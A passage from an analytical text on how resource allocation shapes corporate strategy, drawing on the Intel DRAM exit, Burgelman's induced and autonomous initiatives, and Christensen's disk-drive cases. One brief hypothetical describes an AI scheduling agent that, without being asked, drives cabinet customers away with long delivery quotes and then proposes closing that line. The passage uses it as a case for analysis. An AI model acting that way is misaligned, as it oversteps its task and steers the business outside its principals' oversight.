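Noda and Bower found that both companies settled the matter through a series of decisions. Managers of the cellular unit asked for money, headquarters granted some of it, and the next request depended on how the last had turned out. The companies differed in their structural context. U S WEST's top managers pressed new businesses for early profits, which discouraged the cellular managers from proposing expensive expansion. BellSouth's top managers were more patient, and encouraging results raised their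 confidence, which led to larger requests and more generous funding. Noda and Bower called this escalation of commitment and described the opposite sequence at U S WEST.

A few rounds of budgeting can take two companies far apart. Suppose both start by giving a new mobile telephone unit $10 million a year, and both units earn 12% every year. The first company counts anything above 10% as a success and raises the budget by a quarter each round. The second wants 15% and cuts the budget by a tenth each round. After six rounds, the first company is spending about $38 million a year and the second about $5 million, although the units performed identically and nobody at either company had to decide whether mobile telephony matters.

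This design is better than a single case because the companies shared a starting date, a technology and a corporate ancestor. But U S WEST served fourteen western and midwestern states, many of them thinly populated, while BellSouth served nine in the Southeast. Cellular networks are cheaper per customer where people live close together, so some of the gap may reflect geography. Top managers also have quite a large role in the comparison, since they decided how patient to be. The comparison supports the claim that allocation decisions add up to a strategy, but it does not show that top managers have no influence over that strategy.

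### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel is the case most often cited for the stronger claim, that people lower in a company can change its strategy while those at the top still believe in the old one. Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded Intel in 1968, and its first great success was dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Intel had created the DRAM market, and Burgelman (1991) notes in the teaching case *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* that it had long seen itself as "the DRAM company". Andrew Grove, Intel's president in the 1980s, later wrote that even ten years into the business "Intel still stood for memories", in a passage quoted by the business website Commoncog.

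By then Intel's share of the DRAM market had collapsed, from 82.9% in 1974 to 1.3% in 1984, according to Burgelman's 1994 article "Fading Memories". Rivals, increasingly Japanese ones, made the chips more cheaply and brought out new generations sooner. Meanwhile Intel had developed other products, including the microprocessor, a chip that contains a computer's central processing unit. In 1981 IBM chose an Intel microprocessor for its first personal computer.

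The products shared factories, which made their chips on thin silicon discs called wafers. When capacity was short, production planners and finance staff decided each month how many wafers each product would get. Their rule was to give capacity first to the products with the highest profit margin per wafer.

In this invented example, a factory can process 1,000 wafers a month. A wafer of microprocessors earns a margin of $900, a wafer of EPROMs (memory chips that keep their contents without power) earns $700, and a wafer of DRAMs earns $100. The planners fill all microprocessor orders first, then all EPROM orders, and use whatever capacity remains for DRAMs. DRAM customers would take 800 wafers a month throughout, and the world market for DRAMs doubles every year.

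| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers ordered as microprocessors | 200 | 350 | 500 |
| Wafers ordered as EPROMs | 300 | 400 | 450 |
| Wafers left for DRAMs | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| World DRAM market, in wafers | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| The firm's share of that market | 25% | 6% | 0.6% |

In two years, DRAMs' share of the factory has fallen from half to a twentieth. Nobody has changed the rule or proposed leaving the business, and every monthly allocation was sensible. If a manager in the third year insisted on filling the DRAM orders first, because DRAMs were officially the company's core product, the factory's monthly margin would fall from $770,000 to $260,000. In practice the shift away from DRAMs would reinforce itself, because chip makers learn to waste fewer wafers on a product as they make more of it. A product that loses capacity therefore gets more expensive to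 make, and its margin falls again.

Something similar happened at Intel. Grove recalled in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) that by the time top management decided to leave the memory chip business, only one of the company's eight factories was still making the chips. According to another teaching case, Burgelman's *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005), Intel still officially regarded DRAMs as critical at the end of 1984, although other products had already replaced them as its core business. Managers believed that developing memory chips kept the company's manufacturing technology up to date, and that customers wanted to buy a full range from one supplier. Engineers kept designing the next generation of DRAMs while planners gave the chips less and less manufacturing capacity.

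The formal decision came in stages. In November 1984 Moore, then chief executive, and Grove decided not to put a newly developed DRAM into production. Some months later, by Grove's account (quoted on a consultancy's blog, SKMurphy 2022), they were still discussing what to do when Grove asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered at once, "He would get us out of memories." Grove suggested that they walk out the door, come back and do it themselves. Intel announced the exit in the autumn of 1985.

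In Burgelman's interpretation, the middle managers who allotted Intel's wafers had in effect taken the company out of DRAMs during 1983 and 1984, and Moore and Grove then ratified the result and moved the company's engineers to microprocessors. Grove's story is usually told as an example of courageous leadership, and it did take courage, since Intel then had to close plants and dismiss thousands of people. But it leaves out most of how the strategy changed.

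### A rival history

*Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) gives top management more of the credit. Lécuyer, a business historian who drew on Grove's papers and interviews, traces the crisis to Intel's poor manufacturing. In 1983 orders exceeded capacity, and two senior executives, Eugene Flath and Willard Kauffman, decided to reserve the factories for the most advanced and profitable chips and have Japanese firms make the oldest ones. By this account, the allocation that squeezed out DRAMs was a policy that Moore and Grove supported.

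The two histories differ mainly in how they describe the events. Moore and Grove could have approved a policy of putting profitable chips first without seeing that it would end the memory business. Lécuyer relies on a 2007 interview with Flath as evidence of the policy. Flath gave the interview more than twenty years after the events, and after Intel had demoted him, so it cannot establish what Moore and Grove understood in 1983.

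Lécuyer's article also reports that most American chip makers left the DRAM business in 1985, which complicates the usual moral more seriously. Some of them may have used similar allocation rules, but the simplest explanation is that Japanese competitors had made the business unprofitable for nearly everyone. Intel would probably have had to leave under any rule, but its rule affected when it left and whether it had another business to move into.

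The monthly allocations got Intel out of DRAMs, but turning it into a microprocessor company also required deliberate choices at the top. In the early 1980s Intel's most profitable line was EPROMs, and microprocessors brought in only about a third of sales. A rule that favoured margin would have favoured both. Then from the autumn of 1984 Japanese producers cut EPROM prices by 90% in nine months. Moore and Grove reduced the company's commitment to EPROMs and concentrated its engineers on microprocessors. They also refused to license the new 386 processor to other manufacturers, a break with normal industry practice that nobody in production planning could have decided on.

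Burgelman (1991) argued in *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* that selection inside a firm, where projects compete for resources, may combine with selection by the market. Intel did well because both favored the same products. If its rule for allocating factory capacity had rewarded, for example, the number of chips per wafer, the company might have kept making memory chips at a loss.

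### How much a few cases can prove

The research is also limited because most of it consists of close studies of one or two firms, chosen because something striking had happened to them. Companies whose capital budgets simply carried out their plans are unlikely to be studied. Like Mintzberg's histories, the cases therefore cannot show how often resource allocation forms strategy.

Hindsight is as much a problem with the Intel evidence as it was with Honda. Burgelman began his research at Intel in the late 1980s, when everyone he interviewed knew that microprocessors had won, and Grove's famous conversation became public in a book published eleven years after it took place. Hindsight affects market shares and factory counts less, so the pattern at Intel is better established than what anyone there intended. Bower's study is less exposed to hindsight because he watched projects while they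 were still under way.

Simulation might eventually help, because a researcher can run the same firm many times with different rules. *The Core Concepts of Resource Allocation* (de Planque, 2021), a student thesis at Delft University of Technology, models a firm whose corporate manager, division managers and venture leaders choose among investment opportunities. Loosening the structural context and strengthening the strategic context produced more projects outside the core business, as Burgelman's theory predicts. Better communication, which researchers expect to have the same effect, made no significant difference to the projects carried out, and greater diversity among managers eventually reduced them. De Planque set many of the model's parameters by trial and error, so the results that match the theory show mainly that it is consistent enough to program.

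### Who wrote the rule?

One objection to this account is that top managers write the rules. Burgelman lists resource allocation rules as part of the structural context, which top managers control. If Intel's leaders adopted or approved the margin-per-wafer rule, then the planners who applied it were carrying out their leaders' strategy, and Intel's exit from DRAMs was a case of good delegation.

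Lécuyer's history makes the objection stronger than it first appears. In the 1970s Moore and Noyce had a clear strategy of being first to market with difficult chips, charging high prices while nobody else could make them, and dropping each product once competitors had copied it and driven the price down. By 1984 DRAMs were the kind of product this strategy called for dropping, so the planners were arguably more faithful to the founders' original intentions than the founders were.

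This is partly right, because a rule can steer a firm powerfully. In the invented factory, the same planners working under a rule of "DRAMs first" would have kept 80% of the wafers in memory chips every year, and the firm would have become a different company. Moore and Grove could have imposed such a rule at Intel at any time. Burgelman found that after Grove became chief executive in 1987, Intel's strategy did come from the top and governed what people did, but it later left the company dependent on processors for personal computers.

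But people who write a rule do not choose everything that results from it. When DRAMs were Intel's most profitable chips, putting margin first and being the memory company required the same allocations, so nobody had to choose between them. When the margins changed, the two goals required different allocations, and the rule determined which one the company followed. Intel's leaders had endorsed both goals and did not see until late 1984 that they could not have both. By then, the factories had already changed over. A leader who sets a rule controls the resulting strategy only as far as that leader can foresee the rule's effects or checks often enough to discover them.

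The earlier notation, S = f(G, O, E), has no separate term for an allocation rule. Such a rule is more specific than a stated goal and more general than an operational decision, and the cases suggest that it often matters more than either. This counts against the strong form of the thesis when leaders write the rule and watch its results, but when they state only a goal, someone else has to supply the rule.

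The shop owner's agent would have to do this almost immediately. In the original example, snacks and gifts each earned $2,000 a month. Suppose the snacks need twenty feet of shelf and $1,000 of stock, and the gifts need ten feet and $6,000. An agent that ranks goods by profit per foot of shelf will fill the shop with gifts, which earn $200 a foot against $100 for snacks. One that ranks them by profit per dollar of stock will fill it with snacks, which earn $2 per dollar against 33 cents for gifts. Either rule is a fair reading of "make a profit", so an owner who never asks which one the agent uses has let it decide whether to run a gift shop or a snack shop.

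## Induced and autonomous initiatives

An agent that stocks a shop by profit per foot of shelf has determined what kind of shop it is, but it has not necessarily thought of a strategy. Firms also find it hard to tell who among their own staff came up with a strategy. When the retail chain became a food business, the Lisbon manager had the idea, the regional manager pushed for it and the capital committee funded it, so any of them could claim the credit. Burgelman's distinction between induced and autonomous initiatives helps to divide that credit.

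An induced initiative is a proposal that fits the firm's current concept of its strategy. An autonomous initiative comes from below and falls outside that concept. Burgelman used "concept of strategy" to mean the firm's more or less explicit theory of what it has done well so far, which gives employees categories for recognizing opportunities. The retail chain's categories would be something like gifts, tourists and city-centre shops. A branch manager's request for a rack of painted tiles fits these categories and is therefore induced, while a request for a sandwich cabinet is autonomous.

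An initiative's size has little to do with whether it is induced or autonomous. In *Unplugged*, Burgelman (2015) looked back on his early work and pointed out that a new microprocessor costs Intel hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and billions to manufacture, yet it is an induced initiative because Intel knows how to do it. Autonomous initiatives usually start small and involve something the company is not sure it can do well.

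In *A Model of the Interaction of Strategic Behavior, Corporate Context* (1983), Burgelman claimed that current strategy induces some behaviour, while autonomous behaviour comes before changes in strategy. In the 1970s he had studied a large company that set up a division for new ventures partly because ventures had already sprung up in several other divisions, before top managers had any strategy for diversifying. This did not fit Chandler's rule that structure follows strategy. In Burgelman's account, the rule holds for induced initiatives, but autonomous ones can change both structure and strategy.

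Burgelman's *Corporate Entrepreneurship and Strategic Management* (1983) argues that top managers contribute mainly through "strategic recognition rather than planning". It recommends that they control the amount and pace of change and leave most of its content to the people below them.

The claim that changes in strategy start with autonomous initiatives from below is partly true by definition. If "autonomous" means outside the current strategy, any initiative from below that changes the strategy has to be autonomous. But the claim could still be false, because changes might start with a decision at the top or a shock from outside.

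### Disobedience, approved trials and accidents

Disobedience means breaking an instruction. If the chain's headquarters orders every branch to close at eight and the Porto manager stays open until ten, the manager has broken a rule but is still selling gifts to tourists, so the strategy has not changed. The Lisbon manager's sandwich cabinets broke no rule. An initiative can be both autonomous and disobedient if leaders have forbidden the new business, but people often pursue autonomous initiatives with money they are allowed to spend.

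If headquarters picks five branches to sell coffee for three months before deciding whether to continue, the branch managers are carrying out an induced initiative, because top managers chose the question, the budget and the decision date. This is true even though coffee is about as far from gifts as sandwiches are. A venture division is harder to classify. When top managers tell it to find new businesses, they approve the search but not any particular business it might find, so a venture that starts there can still be autonomous.

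Accidents can look like initiatives in hindsight. Honda's team in Los Angeles did not choose the oil leaks that left it with only the Super Cub to sell. Taking the Super Cub to sporting goods shops was an initiative, because people saw an opportunity and pursued it. Burgelman's idea that firms produce variations and keep a few of them comes from evolutionary theory. But genetic mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, while autonomous initiatives, Burgelman wrote in a retrospective, usually consist of deliberate acts by leaders below the top. These initiatives typically combine the company's existing skills in a new way, according to *autonomous strategy process*, a Managing Research Library reference entry based on his later work.

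A program that shows online customers randomly chosen prices only produces variation. A program comes closer to taking an initiative when it acts on what it has learned in a way its task did not specify, for example by proposing a new product.

### How a side project becomes official

Burgelman followed new ventures from an idea in the laboratory to a business with several products. An autonomous initiative needs a champion, who finds some people and money and pushes for early results. Middle managers then have to win over top managers, who revise the official strategy to fit the initiative. Burgelman called this revision retroactive rationalizing.

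In his McGill doctoral dissertation, *From Autonomous Strategic Behaviour to Emergent Strategy*, Mirabeau (2009) traced several projects through these steps at a large, unnamed maker of telecommunications equipment. The clearest case began in 1999 in the support organization, whose engineers fix faults in customers' networks. One product kept failing at a customer's site, and a director assigned three people to work on tools that would make it easier to support.

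The project clashed with the official strategy in two ways. Engineers were supposed to charge all their time to customers' cases, which was impossible for preventive work, and the support organization wanted to offer the same service for every product. Other managers also kept pulling the three engineers away for emergencies.

The team relied on other groups' resources. It took over tools from another line of business, and a design group paid for some of its work out of a development budget. After seeing a demonstration of one of the tools, a customer asked the designers to build it in. In early 2001 the support organization added "product supportability" to its strategic objectives. The team had 17 people by the end of that year and 59 in 2003, when the objective became "design for supportability", meaning that designers should make new products easy to support from the start.

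### Twenty-four projects in ten years

Mirabeau studied 1997 to 2006 in half-year periods. He used 30 interviews, about 2,000 company emails and 89 sets of presentation slides in which managers had set out priorities and results. From the slides he listed the categories that made up the official strategy in each half-year. He then compared each project with the list in force when it began, and counted it as a realized strategy if it lasted at least two years.

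The best feature of the design is that it compares projects with documents from the time. Mirabeau, Maguire and Hardy (2018), in *Bridging Practice and Process Research to Study Transient Manifestations of Strategy*, explain that interviews alone are not enough because people forget short-lived projects or prefer not to mention them, and may confuse today's strategy with the one in force when a project started.

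Of the 24 projects, 17 were induced, and 15 of those lasted. The other seven were autonomous, and five of those lasted. Mirabeau sorted the seven into four paths by whether the idea was new or recycled from an earlier attempt, and by whether its backers sought support first or started work first.

| | Sought support first | Started work first |
|---|---|---|
| New idea | Tools to make products easier to support | Support passed between time zones; advocates for customers with non-technical problems (ended); second-level support for optical products in India (ended) |
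| Recycled idea | Live data on open cases; call centre in three languages | Tool for tracking installed equipment |

Seeking support first suits people without a budget. A manager in North America wanted the call centre to serve a customer in French, and the director refused because it was an expensive exception. The manager then found a colleague in Latin America who wanted Spanish. Together they presented three languages as the standard way of working, and a committee agreed.

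Directors can start work first because they already control staff and money. One director's engineers were dealing with an outage or two every night, so the director set up teams in other time zones to take over their cases. The vice-president thought this would lower quality but did not stop it. The results were good enough for the company to present the scheme as a best practice in 2001, but it cancelled the scheme in 2003 to save money.

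An abandoned idea can be revived for a new use. Laboratory staff had built a tool to track their own equipment but shelved it because it cost too much. Another team adapted it to count the equipment in customers' networks so that the company could base support fees on network size.

Both projects that disappeared had started work first, and Mirabeau tentatively suggests that this order is riskier. But four of the seven projects started work first, so even if all seven had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have been among those four about 29% of the time. There were probably more than two failures, since a project that lasted a month may have left no slides.

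The study is weaker evidence for Burgelman's theory than it may seem. Burgelman wrote that it had shown how successful autonomous behaviour forms the basis for emergent strategy. But Mirabeau defined emergent strategy as a lasting pattern that did not fit the official strategy when it began, so it could hardly have come from induced projects. He was also generous in judging what had lasted. The company approved the live-data project only in the second half of 2006, just as the study ended, so it can have lasted two years only if one counts the time its manager spent asking for money.

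Mirabeau's list of categories is a better check on the claim that changes in strategy follow autonomous initiatives. Seventeen new categories entered the official strategy after 1997. Only two, both about supportability, grew out of one of the seven autonomous projects. Others followed outside events, such as the staff cuts after the internet bubble burst. The backers of the other four lasting projects attached their projects to categories that senior managers had adopted for their own reasons. Mirabeau and Maguire (2013), in *From Autonomous Strategic Behavior to Emergent Strategy*, the journal version of the study, describe this step as presenting a project as consistent with the prevailing strategy.

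Two out of seventeen is weak support for Burgelman's claim. The rate might be higher across a whole company, since a support organization takes much of its strategy from the company above it. But in this support organization, people lower down were much better at getting their projects accepted than at changing the strategy.

### Three tests for originating strategy

Burgelman's definitions and the telecommunications cases suggest three tests for saying that a person or a machine has originated strategy.

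1. Scope: the initiative lies outside the organization's current concept of its strategy.
2. Resources: the initiative wins money, staff time or capacity.
3. Adoption: the initiative changes what the organization later treats as its strategy.

Each test rules out something that people might mistake for originating strategy. The telecommunications company merged its test laboratories, which was a large project, but the official strategy already called for savings and common standards, so the merger fails on scope. The live-data project failed on resources in 2005, when it was still only a proposal. The customer advocates won resources, growing from 5 people to 17, and customers liked them. But the department that issued billing codes refused to create one for the service because it was not standard, and the team disappeared in the cuts of 2001. (Mirabeau had worked on this project himself,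 so he checked his account against documents and other people's memories.)

An initiative also counts as adopted only if it caused the change in strategy. The director who moved optical support to India in 2004 lost the work to Turkey within months, because other groups were already building up there. Moving support work to cheaper countries became official strategy in 2006, but nothing in the study suggests that the Indian project caused this.

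The tests can apply to a machine because none of them depends on anyone's state of mind. But they apply only if there was an initiative, meaning that someone or something pursued a course of action rather than merely having an effect.

### A salesperson and a scheduling program

Suppose a firm makes refrigerators for hospital laboratories. A cheesemaker phones to ask for one that holds its temperature to within half a degree, and a salesperson sells them one. So far this is only an order. The salesperson then visits thirty other cheesemakers, persuades an engineer to adapt the humidity control as a favour, and sells forty refrigerators in a year.

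Selling refrigerators to cheesemakers falls outside a strategy worded as "refrigerators for hospitals" but inside one worded as "precise cold storage". The wording alone shouldn't decide whether the sales were part of the strategy, because managers can change it afterwards to make them look planned. It is better to look at what the firm was doing at the time. If it paid bonuses only on hospital accounts, the sales to cheesemakers were outside the strategy.

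The engineer's favour is a borrowed resource, and the initiative clearly meets the resource test once the sales director assigns it a second salesperson. The adoption test takes longer to settle. The salesperson has originated strategy if next year's plan names food producers as a market and the designers start working for them, but has only found some customers if the firm just takes the revenue. Either way, the cheesemaker who phoned deserves part of the credit, as did the customer whose network kept failing. The tests can show that a strategy started below top management, but they will not always identify a single author.

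The scheduling program is a harder case. Suppose a furniture factory has 100 machine-hours a week. A chair order takes one hour and earns $150, and a cabinet order takes five hours and earns $1,000. Managers tell the program to deliver as many orders on time as it can, so it schedules the quicker chair orders first. Over a year, demand for cabinets stays at 12 orders a week while chair orders grow from 60 a week to 90, so cabinet deliveries fall from eight orders a week to two. The managers eventually close the cabinet workshop and announce that the firm is a chair company.

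The case seems to pass on resources and adoption, because chairs got the capacity and the official strategy changed as a result, but it fails on scope because the program took no initiative. Each week it did what its target required, much as Intel's planners did with wafers. Cabinets earn $200 an hour and chairs $150, so the same program with a profit target would have filled all the cabinet orders first. The managers who set the target did not intend to leave the cabinet business either, so the program determined the firm's strategy without it or anyone else originating one.

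The answer changes if an AI agent does the scheduling, quotes cabinet customers such long delivery times that they go elsewhere, and then proposes converting the cabinet workshop to chairs. Nobody asked it to turn customers away or to propose investments, and the official strategy still includes cabinets. If the managers accept the proposal and rewrite the plan, the agent passes all three tests.

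The shop owner's agent also poses a problem for Burgelman's model, which assumes a firm that already has a concept of its strategy. The owner said only "make a profit". If that instruction counts as the strategy, every line of goods fits it, so nothing the agent did could fall outside the strategy, and an owner could rule out originality in the agent by being vague. It makes more sense to say that a goal is not yet a concept of strategy. On that view, whoever first chooses what the shop will sell, and to whom, has decided its scope. The agent's opening plan can then serve as the baseline, provided that someone has kept a copy.

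## Resource allocation that follows current customers

Firms also shape their strategy through the initiatives they refuse to fund, because other firms take the markets they decline to serve. In *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, Christensen and Bower (1996) studied such refusals among disk drive makers and asked why companies that looked well managed lost their lead when the technology changed.

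Christensen and Bower combine Bower's account of resource allocation with resource dependence theory, which holds that the outsiders who supply an organization's money limit what it can do. A disk drive maker's money comes mainly from computer manufacturers. According to Christensen and Bower, managers therefore back the projects that powerful customers want. A project for customers who do not exist yet loses support and then funding, even if the technology is simple.

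### Five sizes of disk drive

Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, traced the industry's history using a database of every disk drive model introduced between 1975 and 1994. For each new technology, he compared established firms, which already made the previous kind of drive, with entrants, which were new to the industry. Over this period, the disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. At first, each smaller drive held fewer megabytes (MB) than the drives already on sale.

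| New size | Main customers for the previous size | First customers for the new size | What established makers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-inch, from 1978 | Mainframe makers, who wanted 300–400 MB | Minicomputer makers, who accepted 10–40 MB | Two-thirds never made one, and the rest were about two years late |
| 5.25-inch, from 1980 | Minicomputer makers, who wanted 40–60 MB | Desktop computer makers, who accepted 5–10 MB | Half had not made one by 1985 |
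| 3.5-inch, from 1984 | Desktop computer makers, who wanted 40–60 MB | Makers of portable computers, who accepted 20 MB | 65% had not made one by 1988 |
| 2.5-inch, from 1989 | Makers of portable computers | Largely the same companies, for notebooks | The leading makers all had one by late 1991 |

The small drives spread beyond their first customers. Minicomputer owners wanted about 25% more capacity each year, while the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50%. At those rates, drives that start at 10 MB take about eight years to meet a requirement that starts at 40 MB. Entrants could gain experience in the new market and then take over the old one, and eventually every maker of 14-inch drives left the industry.

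The move to 2.5-inch drives is the best evidence that customers were the reason established drive makers fell behind in other transitions. Companies such as Toshiba and Sharp already bought 3.5-inch drives for their laptops and wanted smaller ones for notebooks, so the established makers followed their customers. If these makers had been complacent, or unable to design small drives, they should have fallen behind here too. This is only one transition, but it is about as close to a control group as one industry's history offers.

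### Seagate's prototype

Seagate was itself a new entrant when it introduced the 5.25-inch drive. In early 1985 its engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive, less than a year after the Scottish firm Rodime released the first one and two years before the start-up Conner Peripherals shipped its own.

Seagate's marketing staff showed the prototypes to existing customers, including IBM. These customers wanted 40 and 60 MB for their next desktop machines and had little interest in a 20 MB drive that cost more per megabyte. The program manager lowered the sales forecast accordingly. The executives then canceled the program because the same engineering effort would bring in more revenue on new 5.25-inch drives.

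It is hard to find a mistake in any of these steps. The customers described their needs accurately, and Christensen thinks Seagate's executives read their market very well. But the buyers who wanted small, rugged drives were outside that market. Conner sold $113 million worth of these drives in its first year, nearly all to Compaq, mostly for portable computers and compact desktops. By the time Seagate began shipping 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth. Three years later, Seagate had still sold almost none to makers of portable computers. Many of its 3.5-inch drives shipped with frames for mounting them in slots made for larger drives.

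Seagate's executives made a formal decision, unlike the planners at Intel who cut memory chip production a little every month, so the case is weaker evidence that strategy can form without top managers. But they were deciding whether one program would earn more than another. The result was a strategy of leaving portable computing to a start-up, a choice that appeared in neither the forecast nor the revenue comparison.

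### Disruptive, radical and badly managed

Christensen called the small drives disruptive technologies, a term he later widened to disruptive innovation. A disruptive innovation starts out worse than existing products on the measures that mainstream customers care about. But its other qualities, such as small size or convenience, attract people at the bottom of the market or outside it, and it improves until mainstream customers want it too. A sustaining innovation improves a product on the measures its customers already care about.

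In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 MB at $50 per megabyte, while a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 MB at $200 per megabyte and took five times as long to find data. The smaller drive was worse for minicomputer makers, but it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which mattered more to desktop computer makers.

The makers of the small drives mostly assembled standard parts in a new arrangement, so the drives were not technically radical. The radical changes in the industry came in components. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on thin-film heads, a new way of making the part that reads and writes the data. Established firms led that change, as they led every other sustaining change Christensen examined. Of the roughly sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried thin-film heads in their first products, and all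 four failed commercially.

Bad management does not explain the evidence well either. When established firms did launch smaller drives, the drives performed as well as the entrants'. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) point out in *Disruptive Innovation* that the same innovation can be disruptive for one firm and sustaining for another. The internet helped catalogue retailers make money the way they already did, but shops could not use it to improve their costs in the same way.

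### Disputes over the evidence

Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, attacked the theory in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. Slate (2014) called her rereading of Christensen's cases the strongest part of the article. Seagate, for instance, had survived, and in 1997, when Christensen's book came out, it was the largest company in its industry, with revenue of about $9 billion. Christensen called the article "a criminal act of dishonesty", according to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*. His co-author Michael Raynor replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that the theory had matured as researchers tested its limits.

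Lepore's point weakens the claim that disruption ruins leading firms, but it does less damage to the account of how Seagate allocated its engineers, because a company can leave a market to others and still prosper. Failure was also so common among drive makers that it is weak evidence of disruption. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all but one had failed or sold their drive business by 1995, but so had 109 of the 129 that entered afterwards. The theory has to explain which firms led each change in drive size.

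The broadest check is *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), in which Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked one or more experts about each of 77 examples from two of Christensen's books. They looked for four elements of the theory. In 24 cases the experts doubted that established firms had been steadily improving their products, in 60 that the products had exceeded customers' needs, and in 30 that the firms could have responded. In 29 cases the established firms did not flounder. Only seven cases (9%) had all four elements.

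These figures are strong evidence against disruption as a general law, but weaker evidence about resource allocation. Cases most often failed to fit the theory on whether products had become better than customers needed. The theory uses that element to explain why the new product eventually wins, but a firm can underfund a new product to serve existing customers whether or not the product later succeeds. The 30 cases in which firms could not have responded are more relevant, since a postal service that lacked the means to build an email business did not miss the opportunity because of its budget rules. An expert quoted in the study thought Seagate did fit the theory, though the company lost its lead only temporarily and drive makers usually responded well.

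Christensen and Bower's own forecast also went wrong. They warned that firms making 2.5-inch drives were ignoring 1.8-inch drives, and that new competitors would displace those firms. By 1995 entrants did control 98% of the market for 1.8-inch drives, whose first large use was in portable heart monitors. But the drives never took over the computer market, and King and Baatartogtokh found that nobody made them any longer.

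Economists instead attribute the delays to new products taking sales from a firm's old ones. Suppose a small drive earns $10 for whoever sells it. An entrant gains the full $10. If half the buyers would otherwise have bought the established firm's larger drive, on which it earns $12, that firm gains an average of only $4 per small drive.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, found that this effect, known as cannibalization, explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and entrants. It held established firms back even though they could innovate more cheaply than entrants and had strong reasons to move first. In the working paper, Igami (2013) estimates how readily buyers switched between drive sizes, models an industry in which firms look ahead and respond to each other, and reruns the model with firms that ignore cannibalization. Because the model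 assumes that firms calculated well, it cannot show how Seagate's managers reasoned. It does suggest that even a perfectly informed and patient drive maker would often have moved late, and that this would sometimes have been the right decision.

### A narrower theory and a separate unit

Christensen argued that earlier statistical tests of his theory used blunt measures and that careful case studies would support him, which led King and Baatartogtokh to check the cases. He and his colleagues also changed the theory. They separated disruptions that begin with the least demanding existing customers, such as discount shops, from those that begin with people who had not bought that kind of product before, such as early personal computers. They dropped the idea that a technology is disruptive in itself, because firms choose how to position it, and they objected to calling any new threat disruptive.

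The narrower theory is more precise, but it is also easier to protect from counterexamples, because its defenders can decide afterwards that an awkward case was never a true disruption. The few predictions made in advance are a better test. Christensen and colleagues report that forecasts for six industries were right in four. Raynor classified 48 Intel-funded ventures from their business plans, without knowing what became of them, and the theory helped to predict which survived. Only about a tenth did, so the test rests on roughly five successes. Konno (2026) reviewed 149 documents on the theory and found basic issues still unresolved.

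The theory's main practical advice is to put a disruptive project in a separate business unit, with its own processes and its own customers. An order for $2 million of small drives hardly matters to a company with $1 billion in sales, but it could keep a unit of thirty people in business. In a study of newspapers facing digital media, Clark Gilbert found that the one that kept its lead had set up a separate venture from the start. He also found that managers gave more money to digital projects when they saw digital media as a threat than when they saw it as an opportunity, but that other habits could still keep a newspaper from changing despite the extra money.

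A separate unit exists because someone with authority exempts it from the rules that govern the rest of the company. The remedy is therefore a deliberate strategy, and it counts against the strong form of the thesis wherever leaders know they need it. Leaders may also reasonably decide against a separate unit. One expert in King and Baatartogtokh's study noted that an established airline would have needed different aircraft, staff, airports and gates to copy its low-cost rivals.

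### Would an AI allocator do the same?

The disk-drive cases suggest the hypothesis that an AI system allocating resources by measured demand and near-term return would underfund new markets, as Seagate did, unless its instructions let it accept losses for a while.

Suppose a shelf of phone accessories in the shop earns $180 a month in profit. Art supplies, for people who do not yet visit the shop, would earn $10 in the first month and double each month until they reached $640. Their total profit would overtake that of the accessories after seven months. An agent that compares only next month's profits sees $180 against $10 and keeps the accessories. A month later the comparison is the same, because the shop still hasn't stocked art supplies.

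A longer horizon would help. Suppose only one new line in ten takes off like this, while the others sell nothing and leave the shelf after two months. An average trial then loses about $90 over one year and gains about $460 over two. The agent would still have to guess the one-in-ten success rate and the $640, because its sales records contain neither.

It is less clear whether AI would make this worse than it is under human managers. If customers determine where the money goes, then in S = f(G, O, E) much of the strategy comes from the circumstances E, and replacing the operator O changes little. An agent also has no bonus or reputation to protect, and it can try a new line cheaply. But human managers sometimes ignore the figures. Kawashima turned down an order worth half of Honda's American sales, and Micropolis, a maker of 8-inch drives, moved into 5.25-inch drives only through enormous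 effort by its managers. An agent that applies its rule consistently would make fewer such exceptions.

There is little direct evidence. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), Dai, Peng and colleagues had five language models act as chief executives of invented companies. The models read conflicting advice from four other executives, then moved capital between business units. Each model handled 13 scenarios once. The most common failure was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of the 65 runs. In one scenario, a business unit in a fast-growing market needed investment while cash was short. The two best plans moved 12% and 14% of the capital, while two models moved only 6% and 7%.

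This looks more like caution than loyalty to old products. In another scenario, the market for a fast-growing unit suddenly shrank by 35%, and the model that moved the least money left it in the growth unit. The researchers also set the thresholds for "too little", and none of the five models was among the strongest of 2026. A closer parallel to Seagate is a simulated firm whose AI agents would not fund a new product without guidance.

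The shop owner could copy the separate unit by giving a second agent one shelf, a small budget and a target such as the number of first-time customers. That would cost at most $180 a month in lost accessory sales, plus the stock. The owner would also have to keep the first agent from choosing what goes on the shelf, since it would consult its sales records and probably pick another kind of phone accessory.

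## When a performance measure replaces the strategy

The shop agent kept phone accessories because they would earn $180 next month. It was using next month's profit as a stand-in for what the owner wanted, which was profit over the whole lease. Large organizations depend on such stand-ins. Managers can't count customer loyalty or good service directly, so they count repeat visits or survey scores. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied surrogation, their term for treating a performance measure as if it were the strategy it was meant to represent.

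A performance measure can differ widely from the strategy it replaces. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) points out that customers can rate only what they notice right away, yet firms use the ratings to set bonuses, hire staff and shape strategy. For example, most drivers can judge whether a mechanic was friendly but not whether the brakes were fitted properly.

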